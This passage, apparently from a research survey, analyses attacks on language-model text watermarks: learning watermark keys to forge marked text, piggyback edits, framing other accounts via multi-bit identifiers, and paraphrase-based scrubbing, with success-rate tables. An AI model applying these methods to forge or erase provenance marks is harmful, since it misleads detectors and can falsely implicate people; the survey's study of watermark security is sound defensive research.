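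With 10,000 training samples, a KGW detector set to a nominal false-positive rate of 1% flagged between 70% and 99% of DITTO's forgeries as watermarked. In one series of tests, the share rose from 49% with 4,000 samples to 70% with 10,000. The same detector also flagged between 8% and 14% of the unmarked text that the attacker's models wrote, so the forgeries should be judged against that baseline rather than the nominal 1%.

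An and colleagues also claim that DITTO works on SynthID, which has no green list. It did for creative writing, with pass rates of 84% and 87%. For book reports it barely worked, with rates of 13% and 6%, against 9% and 7% for unmarked text. Their conclusion that DITTO has a "universal ability" to imitate statistical bias therefore goes well beyond their results.

*B⁴* (2024) uses distillation for scrubbing. The attacker trains a proxy model on text from the watermarked model and uses the proxy's probabilities to approximate the marked distribution. A paraphraser then rewrites marked text to stay close to its original meaning while making it less likely under the proxy. The attacker needs marked text but no description of the watermark, and does not have to work out which patterns in the proxy's probabilities come from the key.

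### Guessing which part of the context matters

An attacker who counts tokens must decide which preceding tokens to group the counts by. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* that earlier attacks made this choice once and applied it everywhere. Their method, Adaptive Stealing, keeps several hypotheses about which preceding tokens determine the watermark's list of favored tokens, and chooses among them at each step.

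The attacker had 10,000 watermarked texts, no detector, and no knowledge of the key or the watermark's settings. With about 2,000 texts, the new method matched what the 2024 method achieved with 10,000. Between 36% and 48% of its KGW forgeries passed a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 6% to 19% for the 2024 method. Only 4% to 13% of its SynthID forgeries passed.

These figures are far below the 80% that Jovanović and colleagues reported, even for the older method and at a looser threshold. The tests differ in several ways, including text length. The forged texts were only 200 tokens long, compared with an average of about 450 in 2024, and a shorter text has fewer tokens over which an imperfect forgery can build up a high score. The attacker also did not know the watermark's settings. An and colleagues' trial of the 2024 method on KGW gave pass rates of 10% to 42%. An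 attack's success rate evidently depends heavily on the models, the text length and the watermark's configuration, so no single percentage describes how learnable KGW is.

In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang and colleagues tested versions of KGW that use only the leftmost token in the window to choose the list, with windows of one to four tokens. They measured success as the chance that a forged text would score higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 means no better than guessing.

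When the attacker's hypothesis identified the right token, the score was 0.997 for a window of one, 0.994 for two and 0.993 for three. Lengthening the window barely lowered the score because one token still determined the list. With a window of four, the best score was about 0.62, but the hypotheses covered only the three nearest tokens, and the fourth determined the list. An attacker who also tested the fourth token would probably have done much better.

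Counting can fail more completely when the watermark doesn't depend on particular words. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tests the 2024 attack on a watermark based on the meaning of the text. With 2,000 marked passages of 200 tokens, the attack produced no useful forgery, although the detector caught at least 97% of genuine marked text. The paper presents this only as evidence that counting fails, since the attack wasn't used to recover the semantic rule. The test also used far fewer samples than the 30,000 answers used in 2024.

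### Estimating a reused key sequence

All these attacks only approximate which tokens the watermark makes more likely. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*, by Reynolds and colleagues, tries to recover the secret numbers themselves. It attacks a version of the design by Kuditipudi and colleagues that draws each token using the next number in a long, reused list.

The provider first puts the vocabulary into a secret order. To choose a token, it divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token in that order, with each segment as long as its token's probability. A secret number gives a point on the line, and the model outputs the token whose segment contains that point.

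Suppose "overcast" covers the line from 0 to 0.5 and "grey" covers 0.5 to 1. If the model writes "grey", the secret number must be above 0.5. If the model later uses the same number to choose a token that covers 0.4 to 0.7, the number must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Each text that reuses the number can narrow the range further.

This attack requires considerable access. Reynolds and colleagues assume that the attacker can choose prompts, see the probabilities of the top tokens, and query a public detector to check the results. They also assume that the provider always uses the same order and the same list. Their basic method also assumes that every text starts at the same place in the list, so the attacker knows which number produced which token.

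If both the order and the numbers are unknown, an observer can't determine them uniquely, because reversing the order and replacing every number x with 1 − x gives exactly the same text. Reynolds and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity. Like the unknown sign of a spread-spectrum carrier, it does little to protect a watermark that carries no message, since either version produces text that the detector accepts.

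In their simulations, the average error tended to fall as samples accumulated, much as it does for images, but error can fall much faster when an observer is narrowing a range. The width of the range can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of samples, while averaging noisy images reduces the error only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. The Cramér-Rao bound does not apply to narrowing a range, because a small change in the unknown quantity can make an observation impossible. The bound assumes that such a change only makes some observations more or less likely.

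The same feature makes the basic method sensitive to corrupted samples. If someone has replaced a word, the attacker may derive a range that excludes the true number, and later evidence cannot correct the error. Adding or deleting a word is worse because every later token is then matched with the wrong number. By contrast, a few bad images would hardly affect an attack that averages thousands of them. An attacker who gets text directly from the model avoids the problem, but one who collects it from the web would need a method that tolerates contradictions.

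Spoofing doesn't require exact recovery. Reynolds and colleagues successfully forged text on four models, and report that partial knowledge of the order and numbers was enough. In their illustrated example, the detector's evidence for a watermark was nearly as strong for the forgery as for genuine marked text.

### What makes a watermark learnable

Gu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they varied the window and the bias while keeping the training much the same. The table gives their median results in standard deviations above chance, the same scale as a green-list detector's z-score. All texts were 200 tokens long.

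| Preceding tokens in the window | Bias (δ) | Genuine marked text | Student that saw only text | Student that saw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Unigram) | 2 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0 (Unigram) | 1 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The most important factor is how often a secret preference recurs. Genuine watermarked text is about equally easy to detect with any of the three windows, but the student's copy of the watermark weakens quickly as the window gets longer, because the same amount of text is split among more lists.

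Halving the bias is less useful because it weakens the genuine mark about as much as the student's copy. The student trained on text reproduced nearly all of Unigram's signal at either strength, and roughly half of the signal with a one-token window. Designers of image watermarks face the same difficulty when they make a mark fainter.

A strong enough signal can partly make up for a longer window. Gu and colleagues also tested Aaronson's scheme, which boosts some tokens much more sharply than KGW does. Genuine watermarked text scored about 18 standard deviations above chance with windows of two, three or four tokens. The student trained only on text scored 8.4, 2.5 and 0.5. It therefore learned the watermark with a two-token window, which it had failed to do with KGW. However, the scheme's output with that window was very repetitive, which gives a student more chances to see the same context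 and may also inflate the detector's score. With a four-token window, even this very strong watermark was almost unlearnable with the training they used.

A reused key sequence avoids the problem of rare contexts because its numbers recur regardless of the text. Gu and colleagues tested a sequence of 256 elements that could start at any of 256 positions. A student model trained only on text still learned it well enough that a randomly chosen imitation outscored a randomly chosen human text 97% of the time.

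With a two-token window, the student trained on probabilities did no better than the student trained on single tokens, even though it received information about the whole vocabulary at every step. It had not extracted that information. Training it for five times as long on more data raised its score from 1.3 to about 2.3, and Gu and colleagues saw no sign that learning had levelled off. The failure of one student is therefore weak evidence that a watermark is secure. Cayre and colleagues drew a similar distinction for images between the information in the data and the computing needed to use it.

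An and colleagues tested the De-mark attack on KGW with and without access to the model's probabilities. At a nominal 1% false-positive rate, between 89% and 96% of its forgeries passed when the attacker saw the probabilities, and between 82% and 96% passed when the attacker had to infer them from repeated answers. Hiding the probabilities did not stop the attack, though seeing them may still save many queries.

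Common contexts recur in almost any text, so an observer can learn the watermark's preferences in them without steering the model. Jovanović and colleagues took their prompts from a collection of news articles, and the preferences they learned carried over to creative writing and harmful requests. Choosing prompts is more useful when the observer wants to learn about a rare context or the colour of one particular word.

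Access to a detector can mislead an attacker. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) studies a watermark with two channels, one that a public detector reads and one that only the provider can check. An attacker who used the public detector's exact scores learned the first channel and neglected the second. An attacker who instead counted words in marked text learned both and did better. Keeping the detector private would not have stopped this second attacker, because the outputs already exposed the watermark's word preferences.

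## Whether learning a watermark predicts spoofing

If the reasoning from images carries over to text, a watermark should be easier to forge the more often an observer sees each of its green lists used. Unigram uses one green list everywhere, so forgers should do best against it. KGW-1 has a green list for each preceding token, and forgers should do almost as well against it because common words recur constantly. KGW-4 has one for each sequence of four preceding tokens, and forgers should do badly against it because most of these sequences never recur.

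### Forgery rates for eight watermarks

Carmona and colleagues published results in November 2026 that can test this ordering. They watermarked text from OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B and ran up to three forgers against each watermark. The simplest forger used 200 marked texts to count which words the watermark favoured in each context. The second used Jovanović and colleagues' 2024 stealing method on 5,000 to 12,000 texts, and the third trained a copy of the model on 10,000 texts. All three knew the watermark's design but had neither the key nor access to the detector.

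Each forger wrote 600 texts of 200 tokens, and Carmona and colleagues counted how many the genuine detector accepted at a 5% false-positive rate. As a control, they made the counting forger steer its text towards a random list instead of the one it had learned. Only the forger's improvement over this control reflects knowledge of the key.

| Watermark | What selects the secret preference | Counting forger on OPT-1.3B (control) | Best forger, OPT-1.3B | Best forger, Mistral-7B |
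|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing (one fixed list) | 97% (43%) | 100% | 100% |
| k-SemStamp | Meaning of a sentence | 97% (0%) | 97% | 99% |
| SemStamp | Meaning of a sentence | 96% (1%) | 96% | 97% |
| KGW-1 | Previous token | 81% (7%) | 94% | 90% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 76% (15%) | 87% | 94% |
| DiPmark | Several preceding tokens | 5% (5%) | 9% | 8% |
| SynthID | Several preceding tokens | 5% (5%) | 6% | 9% |
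| KGW-4 | Four preceding tokens | 5% (5%) | 5% | 7% |

The watermarks fall into two widely separated groups, and the prediction puts each watermark in the right one. The results also show that the length of the context matters less than how often a watermark's secret preferences recur. SIR uses all the preceding text and SemStamp uses a whole sentence, yet both are easy to forge. Many different passages have similar meanings, so an observer sees the same preferences repeatedly. SemStamp and its variant k-SemStamp have only a few regions of meaning to learn.

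Within the easily forged group, the ranking depends on the forging method. The trained copy forged SIR more often than KGW-1 on both models, while the 2024 method did better against KGW-1 than against SIR. The prediction therefore separates designs that reuse their preferences heavily from those that rarely do, but it doesn't reliably rank the designs in between.

On OPT-1.3B, the control for Unigram, a forger steering towards a random list, passed 43% of the time, although Carmona and colleagues say they discard any result whose control exceeds 35%. Unigram uses a single fixed list, so a random guess that happens to match the true colours of a few very common words will probably help in every text, whereas with many lists such luck averages out. On Mistral-7B, the control passed only 5% of the time and the forger it was compared with passed 89%, so Unigram still appears easy to forge without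 the doubtful OPT-1.3B figure.

The low figures for KGW-4 are weaker evidence of resistance to spoofing than they appear, because it was tested only against the counting forger. Carmona and colleagues did not run the stronger forgers against it, reasoning that it uses its key in the same way as SynthID and DiPmark, which had resisted them. That inference is reasonable, but the counting forger had almost nothing to learn from, since 200 texts contain very few repeated four-token contexts. With 30,000 answers, the 2024 attack forged a KGW variant with a three-token window in more than half of cases.

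SynthID and DiPmark may not have resisted completely either. A rate of 9% means 54 of 600 texts were accepted, whereas a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 30, and chance alone would rarely cause so large a difference. The forger may have learned a little about the key, or its writing style may trigger more false positives. Carmona and colleagues report controls only for the counting forger, so we can't tell which explanation is right from their figures. Even so, a forger that passes 9% of the time at such a loose threshold is of little practical use.

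### A test in which Unigram was harder to forge

The results in *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) contradict the predicted order. The attacking models reworded unmarked texts of 500 tokens, and a forgery counted only if the detector accepted it and it kept the original meaning. One method trained an attacking model on 10,000 examples of text reworded by the watermarked model. Across five attacking models, this method succeeded in 36% to 60% of cases against KGW, but in only 14% to 28% against Unigram.

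The requirement to keep the meaning doesn't explain the reversal, because the Unigram forgeries stayed closer to the original on average. Carmona and colleagues also trained a copy, among other methods, and it forged Unigram more often than KGW-1 on both models. Their forgers wrote freely, while those of Huang and colleagues had to reproduce a given text, but it is not obvious why that difference should favour KGW over Unigram. A list that recurs more often gives an observer more evidence, but a particular training method may not use that evidence well.

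Huang and colleagues also introduced their own method, which uses reinforcement learning and needs only 100 training examples. It forged KGW in 52% to 58% of cases and Unigram in 50% to 55%, so the difference between the two watermarks nearly disappeared. Against PF, a watermark that changes how the model draws each token, it succeeded in 62% of cases with one attacking model, while none of the older methods exceeded 9%.

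When Huang and colleagues doubled the training set from 100 to 200 examples, that same model's success against PF fell from 61% to 25%. They suggest that PF's subtle differences from ordinary text become harder to capture as data accumulate. An observer who used the evidence well would do no worse with more of it, so the drop must come from the training method rather than the watermark.

Huang and colleagues also found that a model trained on text from SWEET, a green-list watermark, passed PF's detector 47% of the time, although the two schemes use their keys quite differently. They attribute this to overlapping vulnerabilities. But knowledge of SWEET's lists seems unlikely to produce text that follows PF's key, so some of the success probably has another cause, such as a change in writing style that raises the detector's score. A control like the random list of Carmona and colleagues would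 help distinguish such effects from learning the watermark.

### Forgers who can query the model

The prediction concerns how often an observer sees each preference, which an observer who can query the model can partly control. In September 2026, Li and colleagues included a small set of spoofing runs in MarkSec that compared two kinds of access. They used KGW with windows of one and three tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and set the detector to a target false-positive rate of 1%.

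Li and colleagues forged texts with two methods. De-Mark queries the watermarked model and reads the scores it gives to candidate tokens, while the 2024 method works from a collection of finished texts. They generated 100 texts with each method for every version of the watermark. They also counted how many of the accepted forgeries scored at least 3 out of 5 with Prometheus, a language model that grades writing.

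| Window | Green share of the vocabulary | De-Mark: accepted | De-Mark: accepted and good enough | 2024 method: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 25% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 1 token | 50% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| 3 tokens | 25% | 100% | 55% | 1% |
| 3 tokens | 50% | 98% | 56% | 1% |

Lengthening the window from one token to three made almost no difference to De-Mark, because an attacker who queries the model can ask about a rare context as easily as a common one. Token scores also help the attacker, but An and colleagues found that De-Mark forges KGW watermarks well without them.

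So the prediction has to refer to the observations an attacker can obtain, rather than those that ordinary text supplies. This also makes security harder to express as a single number. Each De-Mark run used about 20,000 queries about individual tokens, while the 2024 method used 30,000 texts, and Li and colleagues warn that these two quantities are not interchangeable.

De-Mark's forgeries passed the detector more often than genuine watermarked text did. In these runs, the detector flagged only 56% to 80% of the genuine watermarked texts and none of the unmarked ones. A provider keeps its bias towards green words small to protect the quality of the writing, but a forger can use a much stronger bias. This makes the text worse, so between a third and a half of the accepted forgeries failed the quality test. A forger who wants to embarrass a provider with a fluent article would have to discard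 those, but they could still be used to trigger the detector.

### The conflict with the 2024 figures

The 2024 method failed almost completely in MarkSec, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier results. Jovanović and colleagues reported success rates of 54% to 97% across five watermarks, using a detector with a false-positive rate ten times lower than MarkSec's. Carmona and colleagues ran the same method against KGW-1 and passed their detector 94% of the time on one model and 90% on the other. An and colleagues and Zhang, Chen and colleagues also had some success with it against KGW, though less.

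The detector's threshold can't explain the failure, because the looser setting in MarkSec should have made forgery easier. The window can't fully explain it either, since the method failed with a window of one token as well as with three. A weak watermark may have contributed. If the detector missed between a fifth and almost half of the genuine texts, the watermark was presumably also faint in the text the forger learned from. But De-Mark worked well on the same watermark, and a faint signal would more likely lower the success rate than reduce it to the level of false alarms.

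Texts from the 2024 method averaged about 2 out of 5 for quality, lower than De-Mark's 2.5 to 3. If the forger had steered too gently, its writing should have stayed fluent, so poor writing with no watermark suggests that it steered strongly towards the wrong words. That would happen if some part of the attack did not match the watermark or the model. This explanation is a guess, but two other studies report high success against KGW with a one-token window, so the MarkSec result is weak evidence that KGW resists observers who only read its output.

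The disagreement also makes the comparison between the two forgers weaker evidence about the effect of access. De-Mark and the 2024 method estimate the lists differently, so part of the gap between 100% and 0% may come from the methods. A cleaner test would run the same method with each kind of access and change nothing else.

### Forging without learning the key

All these forgers had to learn something from marked text before they could write their own. Piggyback spoofing doesn't require this, because it only alters a few words of a genuine marked text. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, measured how well it works.

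They had GPT-4 make small changes to KGW-marked passages that made them inaccurate or reversed their meaning. Of the edited passages, 94% still scored above the detector's usual threshold of 4 standard deviations. They checked 100 edited passages by hand and judged that 92 read fluently and were either wrong or contradicted the original. In one example, a short biography of Alan Turing gives false dates and calls him American, yet has the same detection score as the accurate version.

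The detector's score barely changes because few tokens change colour. The 200-token KGW passage in the earlier example could lose 47 green tokens and still be flagged. Changing a token can change its own colour and that of any token whose window contains it. Three changed tokens therefore affect the colours of at most 6 tokens in KGW-1 and 15 in KGW-4, well short of 47. A long window makes the key hard to learn but offers little protection against this kind of forgery.

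Pang and colleagues also inserted toxic words at random positions to test how much damage a watermark could survive. For Unigram, KGW and Exp (which changes how the model draws each token), the detector still recognised the median text after insertions equal to more than 20% of its length. An automatic moderation system, which had found almost nothing wrong with the original texts, classed most of the altered ones as violating its rules, with high confidence. Random insertions would look odd to a human reader, so the fluent edits are the more realistic threat.

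In piggyback spoofing, a forger asks the model for a genuine text and then makes a small edit, such as changing a date or adding the word "not". The better the watermark survives editing, the more the forger can change, and it doesn't matter how much the outputs reveal about the key. Carmona and colleagues say that the family of watermarks that providers use "cannot be forged", but they tested only forgers who learn from outputs, so their results don't cover piggyback spoofing. A piggyback forger does have less freedom than one who has learned the watermark, because the model must first write something close to what the forger wants.

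Knowing a watermark's green lists doesn't guarantee a successful forgery either. When Carmona and colleagues gave a forger the true green lists of KeyedLex, a watermark they designed, the detector still accepted only 56% of the forged texts. A forger who knows the lists can still fail to write text that is natural and also scores high enough under the detector's counting method.

### Traces in forged text

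A forger who learns from a limited collection of texts can choose green words reliably after phrases that appeared many times in the collection, but has to guess after rare ones. The provider's own software has the key, so it applies the lists equally well after both. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) used this difference to tell forged text from genuine text after the detector has accepted both.

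Their test therefore measures whether green tokens are concentrated in common word sequences. Genuine text can also show a relationship between colour and frequency, because the next word in a common phrase is often so predictable that the watermark can't influence it. To allow for this, the provider has its model continue from the opening words of the suspicious text, then compares the relationship in the two texts.

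Gloaguen and colleagues tried the method on KGW forgeries made by the 2024 stealing attack and by a model trained on marked text. The table gives the share of forgeries the test caught when they set it to wrongly flag 1% of genuine texts as forged. The measured rate of false flags was about 1% or lower.

| Forger | Window | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
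| 2024 stealing method | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 2024 stealing method | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| 2024 stealing method | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Trained model | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained model | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

These results support the mechanism behind the prediction more directly than the overall forgery rates do. They indicate that a forger's success varies within a single text with how often each word sequence probably appeared in the training collection. The experiment's set-up also supports the mechanism. Gloaguen and colleagues left the trained model out of the three-token test because it could not forge reliably with that window. For this window, they also doubled the watermark's bias to keep the stealing attack's success rate high, so the three-token row isn't directly comparable with the others.

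The test needs a lot of text to work as a defence. At 500 tokens, roughly the length of a short essay, it missed between 38% and 84% of forgeries. The texts in the experiment were 50 to 400 tokens long, and the researchers joined several together to reach the longer lengths. A provider could do the same with a series of posts from one account, but not when a student is accused over a single essay.

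The test also relies on gaps in the forger's knowledge. Gloaguen and colleagues do not guarantee that it will catch future attacks, and they suspect that forgers could avoid leaving the trace by adapting what they learn to the text they are writing. De-Mark might allow this because it can query the model about any context. Piggyback spoofing should also evade the test, because nearly all of the text is genuine. The researchers found that human edits to genuine watermarked text did not cause extra accusations. This is good for honest users, but it also means that a few malicious edits are unlikely to be detected.

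### Attributing text to another user

Multi-bit watermarks, which hide an account's identifier in the text, allow more targeted forgery. In October 2026, Batorski and colleagues showed that an attacker without the key can reword a marked text so that the provider's decoder reads an identifier of the attacker's choice, making the text appear to come from another customer.

This is the closest match in text to the known-message attack on images, because the attacker holds several accounts and knows their identifiers. In the image calculation, if two message bits matched each other in every picture, the observer could estimate the sum of their carriers but never separate them. Batorski and colleagues prove a comparable limit for text. If the known identifiers don't distinguish two positions in the message, no attacker can reliably produce a target identifier that requires telling them apart.

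The tests covered five published schemes on text from four language models, mostly in passages of 200 tokens. With MPAC, the scheme tested most closely, the decoder read exactly the chosen identifier in 96% to 100% of the reworded texts, for identifiers of 8 and 16 bits. Ordinary rewording, without knowledge of the watermark, did no better than chance. Across the schemes, success rose as the known identifiers removed the ambiguity, as the theory predicted. An attacker needed only a single account to forge one scheme's watermark, but a large group of accounts to forge another's. Longer identifiers were harder to forge in short texts, because even the provider cannot reliably embed 64 bits in 200 tokens.

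The attack depends on strong assumptions. The attacker must know the scheme and its public settings, have the original unwatermarked model, and know the identifiers of their own accounts. The provider must use one key for all accounts. The attacker must also see all the next-token probabilities for those accounts, but public services return at most some of them. Batorski and colleagues did not measure how many queries an attacker would need if the service returned only words. They simulated all the accounts on their own computers, so the results do not show that the attack would work on a commercial service.

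The rewording also damaged the text. Two language models rated the attacked versions 2.3 to 3.2 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for ordinary rewording. An attacker who wants to frame someone may not care, as long as the harmful passage survives.

The experiment provides little evidence about the image theory's observation counts, because an attacker who can compare complete marked and unmarked probabilities has almost no host noise to average away. The attack is limited by how much the known identifiers differ from one another. If all of the attacker's accounts share the same bit at two positions, seeing more text does not make up for this.

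## Whether learning a watermark predicts scrubbing

A forger has to pick green tokens, which takes some knowledge of the lists. A scrubber starts with a text full of green tokens and only has to remove enough of them, which any thorough rewrite does without that knowledge. A replacement word is green only by chance. It also changes the context for the words after it, so the detector may check those words against different lists from the ones used to generate them.

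With a longer context window, each changed token removes more of the watermark evidence. Suppose a rewrite keeps each token with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. A Unigram token counts as evidence if it survives, so 70% count. A KGW-1 token counts only if the token before it also survives, which leaves 49%. A KGW-4 token counts only if the four tokens before it also survive, which leaves 17%. Real rewrites keep some phrases whole, so the share probably falls less steeply as the window gets longer.

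Image watermarking researchers would call this a failure of robustness. The security level doesn't measure it, because someone who rewords a text has made no observations. Paraphrasing could therefore remove even a watermark with an infinite security level.

According to the image theory, someone who has learned the secret carriers can subtract the mark from a picture with little damage, while someone who hasn't must degrade the whole picture. If the same is true of text, a scrubber who has learned the watermark's preferences should be able to remove the mark more reliably than ordinary rewriting does, or with less harm to the writing.

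### How much signal rewriting removes

Carmona and colleagues tested the same watermarks against forgery and erasure, so their results can be compared directly. For erasure, they applied each edit to 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts and measured how well the detector could still tell the two groups apart. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. The share of the signal lost is

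1 − (AUROC after − 0.5) / (AUROC before − 0.5).

For example, an edit that lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.75 removes half of the signal. For each watermark, the table gives the loss from the most damaging edit and the best forger's success rate.

| Watermark | Signal lost, OPT-1.3B | Signal lost, Mistral-7B | Best forger, OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW-4 | 93% | 80% | 5% |
| DiPmark | 91% | 92% | 9% |
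| SynthID | 66% | 68% | 6% |
| KGW-1 | 37% | 41% | 94% |
| SIR | 25% | 22% | 87% |
| Unigram | 15% | 18% | 100% |

The erasure ranking is almost the reverse of the forgery ranking, with only neighbouring schemes out of order. Both rankings can be explained by the context that selects each token preference. A preference selected by several preceding tokens rarely recurs, which makes it hard to forge, but changing any one of those tokens can prevent the detector from recovering it. A preference that depends on one token or none recurs often, which makes it easier to forge, but the detector can usually recover it after a rewrite. SIR's preferences depend on the meaning of the preceding text, which rewording mostly preserves.

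The scrubber's knowledge mattered little here. The edits that damaged KGW-4 most came from a paraphraser that Diaa and colleagues had trained to evade Unigram. Unigram lost 15% of its signal to this paraphraser on OPT-1.3B, while KGW-4, which was not used in the training, lost 93%.

SemStamp and its variant k-SemStamp show that a watermark can be weak against both attacks, so the reversed ranking holds only for the other six designs. Forgers succeeded against them at least 96% of the time, and an edit that hides where sentences end removed their entire signal on OPT-1.3B, because their detectors work sentence by sentence. Ordinary paraphrasing removed only 46%.

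Teachers and editors need a strict detection threshold, and at such a threshold a 15% loss of signal can let far more than 15% of marked texts escape. Unigram's AUROC after that loss is about 0.925. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC and a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 39% of the marked texts.

### Window length and the hashing rule

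The six watermarks in that comparison differ in more than their context. Shen and colleagues isolated the context better by comparing versions of KGW. The table shows the share of marked news texts that the detector still caught after ChatGPT reworded them, at a 1% false-positive rate. It also shows the share of creative-writing forgeries made with Jovanović and colleagues' 2024 stealing method that passed at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

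| How the window selects the list | Window | Still detected after rewording | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 1 | 73% | 83% |
| Smallest hash | 3 | 83% | 98% |
| Smallest hash | 4 | 74% | 85% |
| Smallest hash | 6 | 53% | 13% |
| Sum of hashes | 4 | 14% | 17% |

Among the versions that use the smallest hash, a longer window made the watermark much harder to forge and more vulnerable to rewording, as expected. In another test with the same rule, detection after rewording fell to 32% with a 32-token window.

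The two versions with a window of four show that the outcome depends on how many of the preceding tokens influence the list, not just on the window's length. Changing any token in the window changes the list when the embedder adds up the hashes, but most changes have no effect when it takes the smallest hash.

Resistance to forgery does not determine resistance to rewording, however. The smallest-hash version with a window of six and the sum version with a window of four were about equally hard to forge, but the first survived rewording almost four times as often. The one-token version was harder to forge than the smallest-hash version with a window of three, but did worse against rewording. Shen and colleagues attribute this difference in forgery to the smallest-hash version's stronger signal, which gives a forger clearer text to learn from. A stronger signal would also leave more evidence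 of the watermark after rewording.

### MarkSec's comparison of rewriting methods

AUROC does not measure the quality of the rewritten text, so in MarkSec, Li and colleagues counted successful removals with and without a quality requirement. They tested five general rewriting methods on six watermark schemes, three language models and three sets of prompts. None of these methods first learns the watermark's preferences. The tests produced 26,096 outputs from 261 runs of about 100 texts each.

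Their first measure is the share of initially flagged texts that the detector no longer flagged after rewriting. The second counts a success only if the new text also scored at least 3 out of 5 with Prometheus, the model that graded the forgeries. It is a share of all outputs, including those whose watermark the detector had missed before rewriting. The figures are averages for prompts from C4, a collection of web text.

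| Rewriting method | Mark removed | Mark removed and text good enough |
|---|---|---|
| SIRA (rewrites suspicious passages) | 90% | 51% |
| LLMP (a language model rewrites everything) | 87% | 69% |
| SA (edits tokens using the victim model's scores) | 85% | 29% |
| DIPPER (a trained paraphraser) | 82% | 59% |
| RW (searches through many small rewrites) | 79% | 36% |

All five methods removed the mark most of the time, so they differ much more in how often the resulting text was good enough. SA had the most information about the victim model but produced the fewest usable texts. In the SynthID tests on Llama and Qwen, it removed the mark from 186 of 191 detected passages, but only 49 of the results were good enough. Plain rewriting by a language model removed it from 178 of 192, and 170 of the results were good enough. These tests used an open implementation of SynthID, not a provider's live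 service.

The results for individual watermarks broadly agree with those of Carmona and colleagues. DIPPER removed the mark from 96% of detected DiPmark texts, 78% of SynthID texts, 73% of Unigram texts and 65% of SIR texts, averaged over the three models. The Unigram figure is closer than it looks to a loss of only 15% of the signal, because an AUROC of 0.925 could mean that a detector with a 1% false-positive rate misses about 61% of marked texts.

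A low score in MarkSec can mean that the detector missed the watermark in the original texts, rather than that the watermark was hard to remove. On another set of prompts, Dolly, the detector found SIR's watermark in almost none of the original texts, so every rewriting method scored zero. For SynthID, plain rewriting scored 85% on C4 and 52% on Dolly, although it removed the watermark from 112 of the 113 Dolly texts that the detector had flagged.

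### Whether stolen information improved on rewriting

Li and colleagues also tested five scrubbing methods that use stolen information. They ran these on KGW with Llama and C4 prompts, in the same four settings they used for spoofing. The table gives the share of outputs that lost the watermark and were still of acceptable quality. DIPPER was the best general method in every setting.

| Window | Green share of the vocabulary | Best general rewriting | B⁴ | 2024 method | Integer programming | Colour-aware substitution | De-Mark |
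|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 25% | 59% | 72% | 42% | 10% | 20% | 42% |
| 1 token | 50% | 63% | 60% | 41% | 23% | 23% | 27% |
| 3 tokens | 25% | 80% | 78% | 53% | 44% | 46% | 0% |
| 3 tokens | 50% | 80% | 83% | 48% | 55% | 37% | 0% |

B⁴, which imitates the watermarked model with a proxy and steers a paraphraser away from that proxy, was the only method to match DIPPER, a general paraphraser. B⁴ scored between 60% and 83%, and DIPPER between 59% and 80%. B⁴ led by 13 points in the first setting, which is about two standard errors for groups of 100 texts, but the differences in the other three settings are well within chance. The remaining four methods scored lower than DIPPER in every setting.

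The two methods failed for different reasons. The 2024 method removed the mark from between 75% and 88% of detected texts, but many of the results read badly. Colour-aware substitution kept the writing good, with average scores above 4, but removed the mark from fewer than half of the texts. Li and colleagues allowed it to change only a small share of the words, which probably left too many green tokens in place.

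The effect of the window suggests that some of these methods owe much of their success to the disruption caused by changing any word, rather than to knowledge of the lists. Integer programming and colour-aware substitution both did better with a window of three tokens than with one, although the longer window makes the lists harder to learn. If they succeeded mainly by knowing the lists, we'd expect them to do worse with the longer window. Changing a word breaks more contexts when the window is longer, regardless of how the scrubber chose the word.

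In MarkSec, the 2024 method produced almost no successful forgeries, so it had apparently learned little that was useful. It still removed most marks. Because it scrubs by steering a paraphraser, the paraphrasing itself may explain much of the removal. Running each method with random preferences instead of stolen ones would show how much the stolen information adds, but MarkSec did not include this control.

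Several other limits make the ranking uncertain:

- Quality scores came from a model, with no independent human judges. In the general-rewriting tests, Li and colleagues screened the outputs for obvious failures and inspected 251 pairs of texts with the help of an AI coding tool. This removed 20 successes and didn't change the leading method.
- The comparison with stolen information covers one language model, one set of prompts and about 100 texts per setting, and the source texts and detector thresholds could differ between runs.
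- The methods used very different resources. For 100 texts, B⁴ took under 20 minutes and colour-aware substitution about 40 to 46 hours. These times leave out much of the preparation, such as collecting marked text or recovering the green list.

The victim model's settings can also change the scores by as much as the differences in the table. With a one-token window, general rewriting scored 16 to 21 points higher on the chat version of Qwen than on its base version. When Li and colleagues removed the usual chat formatting, the gap shrank to between 2 and 12 points.

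### De-Mark's split result

With a window of three tokens, De-Mark's scrubbing removed no marks, while 98% to 100% of its forgeries passed the detector. This seems more puzzling because in *De-mark*, the method's own paper, removal worked well with the same window and hardly changed the quality of the text.

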